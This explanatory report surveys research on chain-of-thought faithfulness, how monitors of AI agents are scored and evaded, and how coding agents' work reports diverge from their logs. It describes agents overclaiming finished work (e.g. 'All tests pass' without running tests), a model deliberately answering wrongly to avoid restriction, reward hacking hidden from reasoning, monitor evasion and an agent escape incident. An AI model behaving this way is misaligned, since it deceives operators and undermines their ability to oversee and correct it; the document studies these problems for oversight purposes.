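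*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the two approaches by corrupting a reasoning step, cutting everything after it, and tracking the model's internal states. According to Young, work of this kind has found a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the text, after which further reasoning has less and less influence on the answer. If that holds for an agent, the last lines before an action could be the least informative, although a hurried operator would probably read those lines.

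### Can a reader pick out the steps that mattered?

An operator with a long trace and little time has to guess which parts deserve attention. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the wording of a step gives away its importance. They measured importance by restarting the model from many points in its own reasoning. Before a given step, they let it finish 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They did the same after the step:

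importance of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

This avoids planted errors and rows of dots, because the model could have written every continuation anyway. The team counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one response to a geometry problem, the model made two remarks that both read like routine self-checking. The first, that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, changed nothing. The later one, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

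Only 1.8% of the steps written by the study's main model, Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning mode switched off, were consequential. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone found few of these, and training the judges for the task helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8–16% in responses with correct ones. Operators don't know in advance which runs have gone wrong, so they can't count on the higher rate. Even that rate may partly reflect easy cases, because the consequential step in a wrong response was often the line where the model stated its answer.

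The readers in this experiment were language models with at most 32 billion parameters, not people, and the reasoning came mostly from a very small model solving maths problems. A person who knows the subject might do better. The measure also gives almost no credit to a step that the model nearly always gets right, even if the step may be essential, such as adding up the fares for a booking. The experiment therefore shows that fluent text was a poor guide to where a run could have turned out differently, which is close to what an operator looking for decision points wants to know.

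### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the conclusions researchers have drawn from hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; ACL, July 2026). They argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the hint can shape the steps the model writes.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three sets of questions, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the relevant responses unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the responses that had failed. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another test altered the model so that it "unlearned" individual reasoning steps. For one of the three models, at least half of the responses that this test could assess contained a step whose unlearning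 changed the answer.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. They collected the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and the reasoning it wrote without it, then mixed questions and reasoning:

- **Direct effect:** how much more likely the hinted answer becomes when the hint is added to the question but the original reasoning stays in place.
- **Indirect effect:** how much more likely it becomes when the question has no hint but the model receives the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence.

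For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every set of questions, so the reasoning carried the hint's influence even though it never named the professor. This counts against the view that such reasoning is always added after the model has chosen and has no effect on the answer. Results for larger models were less uniform. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning moved the model away from the hinted answer when the hint was in the metadata.

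A further experiment is less convincing. Zaman and Srivastava generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that single responses are often merely incomplete. But any behaviour with a steady chance of occurring is more likely to appear at least once in a larger group. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses at random, a group of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would not explain why the chance stayed almost flat for other hints, but it would also stay flat if the model almost never mentioned those hints. In any case, an operator usually sees only one run.

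Their automatic judge was also weak. It detected only 31% of the genuine mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on responses that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

A hint test is not a complete measure of faithfulness, so the objection holds against anyone who treats it as one. A mention rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of the reasoning had nothing to do with the answer. Zaman and Srivastava say more modestly that the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and that description fits the evidence. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and their argument doesn't refute the finding by Anthropic's researchers that some justifications were false.

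When reasoning carries a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, it looks like an independent argument for the answer. Suppose the "recommended" label leads the agent to write three sentences about the value of direct flights, and those sentences then lead it to book B. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, the text took part in the decision, but the operator wouldn't learn about the label and would have no reason to ask whether the airline had paid for it.

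### From exam questions to a booking

None of these experiments followed an agent through a task. The hint tests, the early tests by Lanham and colleagues and the probe study all used multiple-choice questions, and Du and colleagues worked mainly on maths problems. These formats are easy to measure because the set of answers is fixed and a researcher can repeat a question thousands of times. Exame does report some results on agents, but they are mixed. In a UK government simulation, a monitoring model missed more violations when it could read the agent's full reasoning as well as its log. In other tests, the reasoning helped a monitor find problems it had missed from the actions alone. These results show how useful the reasoning is for detecting problems, not whether it is faithful.

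The percentages do not carry over to agents. Recall questions are an especially poor basis for them, because models hardly need written reasoning to answer them. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, report that written reasoning brings large gains mainly in maths and logic, and often negligible ones on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU. Much of an agent's work has more steps than an exam question and may depend more on what the model writes.

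Two of the findings probably carry over to agents. Something in a model's input can affect its answer without appearing in its written reasoning, and an agent's input is full of possible hints, including labels on web pages, comments in files, earlier messages and remarks by the user. Models also seem to rely more on written reasoning when a problem is harder, and a long task can contain many easy decisions. Choosing among three flights when the prices and connections are already on the page is closer to an MMLU question than to a GPQA one, so the agent may have chosen a flight before it wrote any comparison. Working out whether the traveller can reach a meeting after a delayed connection takes several calculations, so the written steps are more likely to have produced the result.

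The action log has an advantage over displayed reasoning because, as Wang notes, visible steps are more informative when success depends on them, which is the case for explicit tool actions. The rebooking agent restricted its search hours, and this removed night flights from the results whatever its reason. Even if the displayed reasoning includes "they won't want to fly overnight", the operator can't be sure that this was why the agent set those hours. It might have copied them from an example in the search tool's instructions. The operator can still correct the hours without knowing why the agent chose them.

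The operator could test the choice of B by changing one fact at a time, as in the hint test. This requires a copy of the task that cannot make real purchases, and several runs of each version, because a model's output varies. If the agent still books B when the results show B with a change of planes and A as the direct flight, directness did not decide the choice. If it books B in nine runs out of ten with the "recommended" label and in three out of ten without it, the label had a large effect, even if the displayed reasoning never mentions it. Twenty trial runs are far too many for a single €420 ticket, but a company whose agent books thousands of trips could run them before deploying it.

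## When is reasoning text useful evidence, and will it remain so?

Reasoning text can be useful even when it omits much of what drove a decision. If a coding agent writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, a reader knows to check the test. In 2025, OpenAI found that AI models that read agents' reasoning detected misbehaviour considerably better than models that saw only the agents' actions. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor, and in November its researchers predicted that the decline would continue. Most of this evidence comes from automated reviewers that read the full chain of thought, and operators who get only a summary have less information to judge from.

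### What a model has to write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for reading models' chains of thought. It gives two reasons why the text might reveal what a model is doing. Some tasks are too hard for the model unless it writes out intermediate steps (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to (propensity).

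The necessity argument depends on how information moves through a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can return to the start only if the model writes it down and reads it back as input. The model can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps, each depending on the one before, without writing anything. For a longer sequence, it has to pass some of the work through the text, which serves as working memory.

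Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example has to bring twelve colleagues from six cities to one meeting, on time and within a budget. Each booking affects what is left for the others, so the model would probably have to write down partial results, and an operator could check them. However, the agent can restrict a search to daytime flights without writing anything about it. The operator most needs to see the assumption behind that restriction, "they won't want to fly overnight", but it appears only if the model happens to think aloud at that point, which is a habit and not something the task requires.

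Even when a task is hard enough that a model must reason in text, a reader may not find what matters. Korbak and colleagues point out that some relevant reasoning may stay out of the text while harmless-looking reasoning appears in it. In principle, a model could also give words its own meanings, although models learn from so much human language that they don't usually do so. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Many ordinary agent mistakes don't, since deleting the wrong folder or buying a non-refundable ticket takes one tool call.

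Researchers don't know how much of monitoring's past success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their habit of doing so. Hint tests can't settle this, because they mostly use simple questions that a model could answer without writing anything. The distinction matters for whether monitoring will keep working, because a model can lose the habit without any change to its design.

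### Scoring a monitor

Whether reasoning text helps detect problems can be tested directly by measuring how often a reader detects them. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is doing harm. In the paper's experiments, the monitor is another language model. This definition doesn't require the text to be faithful, but the result depends on the reader, so accurate reasoning written in French would be useless to a monitor that can't read French.

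To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer for each run. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of evaluation to get it.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's input and see whether its behaviour changes, much as in a hint test. In one case they gave a model a cybersecurity question and warned that it would not be released if it showed advanced knowledge. One response included the line "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A single wrong answer proves little, because the model may not have known the right one, so this method has to compare many runs with and without the warning. The researchers tell the monitor that the warning was present in both sets, so that it can't succeed just by noticing whether the warning is there.

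A process evaluation uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If every correct solution to a maths problem needs one of a few theorems, and the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those theorems in the reasoning text.

An outcome-property evaluation uses a task whose result is evidence of how the model behaved. For example, the researchers set a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the tests pass, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that decision.

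They then calculate a score for the monitor:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of problem runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two. For example, if 20 of 100 runs involve cheating, and the monitor flags 16 of those 20 and clears 76 of the other 80, its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that guessed by coin toss would score 0.25.

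Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 runs correctly, or 98 if the agent cheated only twice, without detecting any cheating. Its monitorability score would be zero in both cases, which makes the metric suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

The same feature makes the score a poor guide to an operator's workload. Suppose the monitor with a score of 0.76 checks 10,000 runs, 10 of which involve cheating. It will catch 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be worthwhile if the agent can easily retry the step. If a person has to investigate each alarm, the monitor may be useless.

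### How much the reasoning helped

Guan and colleagues gave their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, three different views of the same runs: only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), only the chain of thought, or everything. They describe the results from actions alone as "middling". The monitor did significantly better with only the chain of thought, and generally did best with everything. The advantage of the chain of thought over actions held at every level of reasoning effort they tried.

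The length of a chain of thought made a large difference to how easily it could be monitored. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, while monitorability was "generally quite low" when the monitor had only actions or short reasoning. Developers can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with better monitorability. This costs more in computing, and the team calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax".

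The study found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than its competitors', but the comparison left out every test that involved tools, and OpenAI supplied both the tests and the monitor. Outsiders can now check some of the work because, in April 2026, the team released most of its datasets and the metric's code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a way to make the intervention tests less sensitive to random variation.

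These tests also differ from an operator's job because the monitor always looked for one specified property. If the task is to find out whether an agent tampered with a test, it is clear what would count as evidence. An operator reading a trace often doesn't know what has gone wrong, or whether anything has. A monitor that is excellent at spotting sabotage might miss that an agent's search had excluded night flights.

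More text doesn't always help a reviewer. In the UK government simulation that Exame reported, a model reviewer missed more violations with the full reasoning than without it. A likely explanation is that reasoning often contains the agent's argument for what it is about to do, and a bad argument can persuade a reviewer. A log entry showing access to a system outside the task is suspicious by itself, but may look reasonable if the agent explains why the task requires that access.

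This doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which covered a much wider set of tests, but it is a reason not to assume that the reviewer with the most information is the best. A cautious design would have one reviewer judge the actions before any reviewer reads the reasoning, and send disagreements to a person. Human readers face the same risk, and a later section examines their performance.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show another difficulty in interpreting reasoning text. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks and looked for attacks on third parties outside the permitted scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said that Astra often recognised the task's scope in its reasoning before going beyond it. That is important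 evidence for an investigator, because the actions alone can't show whether the agent had taken in the limits. But the behaviour fell substantially when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so the written recognition didn't mean that the original instructions had been clear enough.

### What changed in 2026

Early in the year, the evidence was encouraging. In March, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published a test of "controllability", or how well a model follows instructions about the content of its chain of thought. For example, they asked a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Scores were low, which OpenAI called "good news". A low score is reassuring because a model that can't follow such an instruction would probably also struggle to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning.

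The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that more than 13 models scored between 0.1% (DeepSeek-R1) and 36.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), with most under 10%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already broken the rule, then used the word four more times.

Six months later, Astra scored 60.9%. Financial Express reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking on the same measure, which covered chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The 0.3% from March isn't directly comparable because it came from longer reasoning, which tends to lower the score. Even so, the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% within one company's models is very large.

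OpenAI also measured monitorability itself, and Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. This result matters more than the controllability score, which shows only what a model can do with its reasoning when asked.

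OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the necessity argument. OpenAI also says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

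The evidence for that last claim includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. Better behaviour may explain this, but if the flags depended on the chain of thought, some of the difference could have come from the loss of monitorability.

OpenAI released the model anyway. Its system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm in a large public release, and monitoring as an additional layer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit", but didn't say how it would define that limit.

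The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI summary that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi writes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

Other companies' models raise similar concerns, though the pattern does not closely follow release dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had the highest score in the March study. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. This claim comes from a forum comment and deserves less weight than a developer's report, but it suggests that some models may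 have been harder to monitor than people assumed before anyone measured it.

### Why models are becoming harder to read

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what causes the change, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It used two proxies for monitorability rather than a single score: how well a model can reason without any chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. These correspond closely to the two reasons for expecting reasoning text to be informative. A model that can do more without a chain of thought has less need to write one, and a model with more control over its text can more easily drop the habit of thinking aloud.

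Pachocki and colleagues found that models get better at silent reasoning when pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve silent reasoning. Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call silent reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

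OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining is already pushing in that direction. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the company's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased model is better still. OpenAI admits that it measured these scores on only a small amount of text. If they are roughly right, much of the pressure on monitorability is recent, which may explain why the results from 2025 looked reassuring.

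The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not materially reduce monitorability. The March study found that one form of reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These studies used different models and measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another, but none of them establishes a general effect of reinforcement learning.

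The link between the proxies and actual evasion is also uncertain. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. An increase in controllability is therefore a warning, but it can't be used to calculate how many violations monitors would miss.

Architecture could matter more in future. The necessity argument holds only while long calculations have to pass through readable text, and researchers are experimenting with models that can carry out many more steps internally. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the 2025 joint paper and later at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. Outsiders can't easily check this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies publish independently verified reports on how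 much step-by-step reasoning their models, including unreleased prototypes, can do without readable text. The verifiers could rely on interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel, so they wouldn't need to see the designs.

Cost adds to the pressure. Long reasoning is easier to monitor, but it is slower and more expensive, so a company serving millions of requests has good reason to shorten it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, warned in January that technical and commercial pressures could take away this means of monitoring a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with experts and looks beyond chains of thought to how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

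Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, shares much of this concern but is more optimistic that developers can address it. In December, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, he acknowledged that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning better than earlier Claude models. He argued that developers can still track specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they make independent monitors more capable as the models grow. This is plausible when an agent's actions show evidence of misconduct. It is less reassuring for an operator who wants to know why an agent made an ordinary choice, because the reason may not appear in the text that the monitor reads.

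### Does training on the reasoning spoil it?

Developers directly control one possible cause, which is rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding raw reasoning from customers is the worry that such training makes the text less revealing, and there is now some direct evidence that it does.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the training process could see the model's reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process could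 not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Given that comparison, the training pressure probably caused the change, although this was one small run and not part of any production model. The result is worrying for operators because the reasoning text looked better as the behaviour got worse.

Korbak and colleagues also worry that publishing the reasoning would push companies into such training. They say this could happen less obviously too, if people who rate a model's answers see its reasoning and let it influence their ratings. They do not recommend for or against showing chains of thought to users.

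An absolute ban on training the reasoning might also have a drawback. Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both say that supervising individual reasoning steps could make models safer, perhaps by enough to justify some loss of monitorability, though neither treats this as established.

### What could supplement the text?

A model's activations are available even when it writes nothing. Developers can train probes, like those in the previous section, to look for activation patterns associated with misbehaviour. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring system already begins with such probes. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

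OpenAI tested this system on the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In a real incident in September, it flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results come from OpenAI, and the first test used an incident its engineers already knew about. The results are evidence that the layers work in combination, but they don't show how much the probes contributed.

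Probes are therefore mature enough to warn an operator that something resembles a known problem, but they don't give a reason that the operator could assess. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would take further research breakthroughs to turn the detailed study of models' internals into reliable tools for overseeing agents. Operators of commercial models also have no access to the activations, so they would depend on the developer to run the probes and pass on the warnings.

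Another approach is to question the agent after a run. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote while answering. Monitorability improved substantially in many of their test environments, though they describe the finding as preliminary. Operators can ask follow-up questions too, but with most commercial models they will see only the answer, not the new chain of thought.

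Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells a reader about another:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

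An agent's reasoning is highly informative in this sense if the operator thinks flights A, B and C are equally likely before reading it and has no doubt afterwards that the agent will book B. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or further training on artificial documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning text more relevant to the final answer.

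This research is at an early stage, and the training rewards reasoning text for predicting what the agent will do, which is a narrower goal than honesty. "I will book B because it is direct" correctly predicts the booking even if the agent chose B because it was labelled "recommended". Such training could therefore help a monitor foresee an agent's actions while giving an operator the wrong reason for them.

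## Do agents' reports match what they did?

Coding agents leave most of their work out of their final reports, and they often claim more than they established. Operators can catch these faults more easily than unfaithful reasoning, because a final report consists mostly of claims about past actions, which can be checked against the action log. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, the operator can look for the test run.

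### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison on a large scale. Their data came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. It held 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, with Claude Code responsible for 83% of the sessions. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, then matched reports to logs in four steps:

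1. A language model split each report into separate claims about what the agent did, did not do or achieved.
2. If a claim named a file or command, software matched it to the first log entry containing that name.
3. Another call to a language model, the adjudicator, looked for a fitting action for each claim that the software could not place.
4. The researchers counted the log entries that no claim had matched.

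On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims.

The figure reflects brevity more than concealment. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. "I updated the twelve settings files" would count as mentioning one action.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list against the log using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part, and they told the model not to guess at unstated actions. A list that correctly named four of 59 actions and included no wrong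 ones would score only 0.127, so this result also largely reflects the reports' length.

A sparse report is a weak sign to an operator that the work went badly. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### Drifting back to the plan

Agents often state a plan and then depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports follow the plan or the actual work in such cases. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of six action types and calculated two quantities:

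divergence = 1 − share of planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order

drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose with divergence (the correlation was 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports did tend to resemble the plan more than the log.

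Part of this trend is a result of how the measure is defined. When an agent follows its plan exactly, every planned step is also in the log, so the report cannot fit the plan better than it fits the log. The cases where agents departed furthest from their plans are more informative, because those reports could have followed the log but tended not to.

Suppose the rebooking agent planned to check the hotel's cancellation terms before buying a ticket, skipped that step, and reported "Checked the hotel and rebooked the flight". An operator who had approved the plan would have little reason to doubt the report. The study doesn't show how often reports contain false statements like this, because it compared only the types and order of actions. It also doesn't show that agents intend to mislead.

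### Thin or false?

The study also used the adjudicator to identify claims that the log did not support, but this part failed its validation check. The researchers checked 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The adjudicator counted too many claims as supported, 67% compared with 36% in the hand coding.

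Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% of claims classed as unsupported across the whole data set, though they consider that figure a lower bound. They argue that the one-in-eleven result still holds, because a generous adjudicator could only have increased the number of actions counted as mentioned.

This is one reason they call the reports thin evidence rather than false. The other is that a claim can be true without support in the log. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. The tests might well have passed if anyone had run them, but nobody had. "Thin" understates the problem in some of their other examples, such as an agent that reported pushing its changes to a shared server when the log contained no push.

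An agent's report can compress the log by describing many actions with one true phrase, such as "updated the payment module" for nine edits. It can also omit something altogether, or make a false statement that contradicts what happened. Operators need compression, and many omissions are harmless. For example, knowing that the agent mistyped a command and immediately corrected it would not change what the operator does next.

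An omission matters when it hides a decision point. The report "Your trip is rebooked on flight B, direct, arriving at 17:40" may be true in every detail, but the operator can't tell from it that the agent never looked at night flights.

### Claims of finished work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not justify. They call such claims "unfaithful", a word that here refers to accounts of past work, not to explanations of what caused a decision. The sample came from developers who publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold for company software.

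The team also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often the agent had done real work but drawn too broad a conclusion from it. The first example below comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and the others from Yang and colleagues.

| Claim in the report | What the records showed |
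|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The agent had searched the test files but had not run them |
| "Pending todos: 6 → 14" | There were ten: six old ones and four new |
| "Done" | 225 tests had passed, but the agent had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project |
| "deployed and healthy" | The health check applied to an older version |
| The plugin "should start normally" | It had started only in a test with a stand-in for the real program |

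Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simpler kind of claim. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, asked them to describe the scope of their review, and checked which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. All the files would have fitted into each model's context window at once.

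In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. A language model compared the reports from these runs with the list of missed files and found that 52.8% claimed a complete review, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. Some models, such as Grok-4.6, mostly did not mention the gap, while others, such as Claude Sonnet 5, more often claimed to have read everything.

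The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

These rates should not be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly against Claude Opus. For evidence from ordinary use, they cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment (not of all sessions) in that analysis.

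Developers have also started to measure this. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave the model a prepared record of coding work and asked for a summary. The record contained failures that a user would probably overlook, and the model left them out of its summary only 3.7% of the time. This is much better than the results of Smyth and colleagues, but the task was different, because a failed test appears in the record, whereas a file that the agent never opened leaves no entry.

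Subagents add another source of error. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, the agents opened more of the files, but in 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, they did not disclose that anything was missing. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

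Agents may give misleading reports because their training rewards a convincing report whether or not they did the work. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3 and tried to correct them by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

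Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built and improved other agents, found nine reports that contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator with little time should check claims of completion first.

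### How a report can steer its reviewer

A reviewer who checks an agent's work may still be influenced by reading the agent's account of it first. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe this hazard for code review inside AI laboratories in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including the functional resonance analysis method, which analysts use to look for ways that harm could arise even when every part of a system works normally.

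Carlucci and colleagues model a laboratory in which the reviewer receives the agent's code and its explanation as one package. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then checks that the code fits the stated intention instead of working out independently what it does. They call this "rationale-anchored review" and argue that it can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Automated monitoring may come too late to help. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI's review of its internal agents arrives about 30 minutes after a session, by which time a person may have accepted the code.

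This is a hazard analysis, not an experiment. Carlucci and colleagues based their laboratory on public documents, observed no reviewers and did not estimate how often anchoring happens. They say only developers have the data to confirm it. A laboratory could test this by giving some reviewers the code with the explanation and others the code alone, then counting the planted faults each group found. In the meantime, showing reviewers the changes and test results before the explanation, the same precaution as with reasoning text, would take very little effort.

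### What a log can and cannot settle

A complete log can disprove an agent's claim as well as support it. If an agent says it pushed its work but the log contains no push command, it did not push the work that way. A log is complete only if it includes subagents' activity, which some products store separately. Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before they could say which files an agent had missed.

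The log doesn't record the agent's intentions or the sources it never opened. An operator can find the unopened sources only by comparing the log with a list of what the agent should have read. The log does record searches that found nothing, but an empty result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the agent searched in the wrong place.

A log can also look complete when the agent has filtered out part of the output. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the summary line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The checker can print that line even when it has found errors, but the agent reported "All clean". The log correctly recorded what the agent's command returned, but the filter would have removed any errors the checker had listed.

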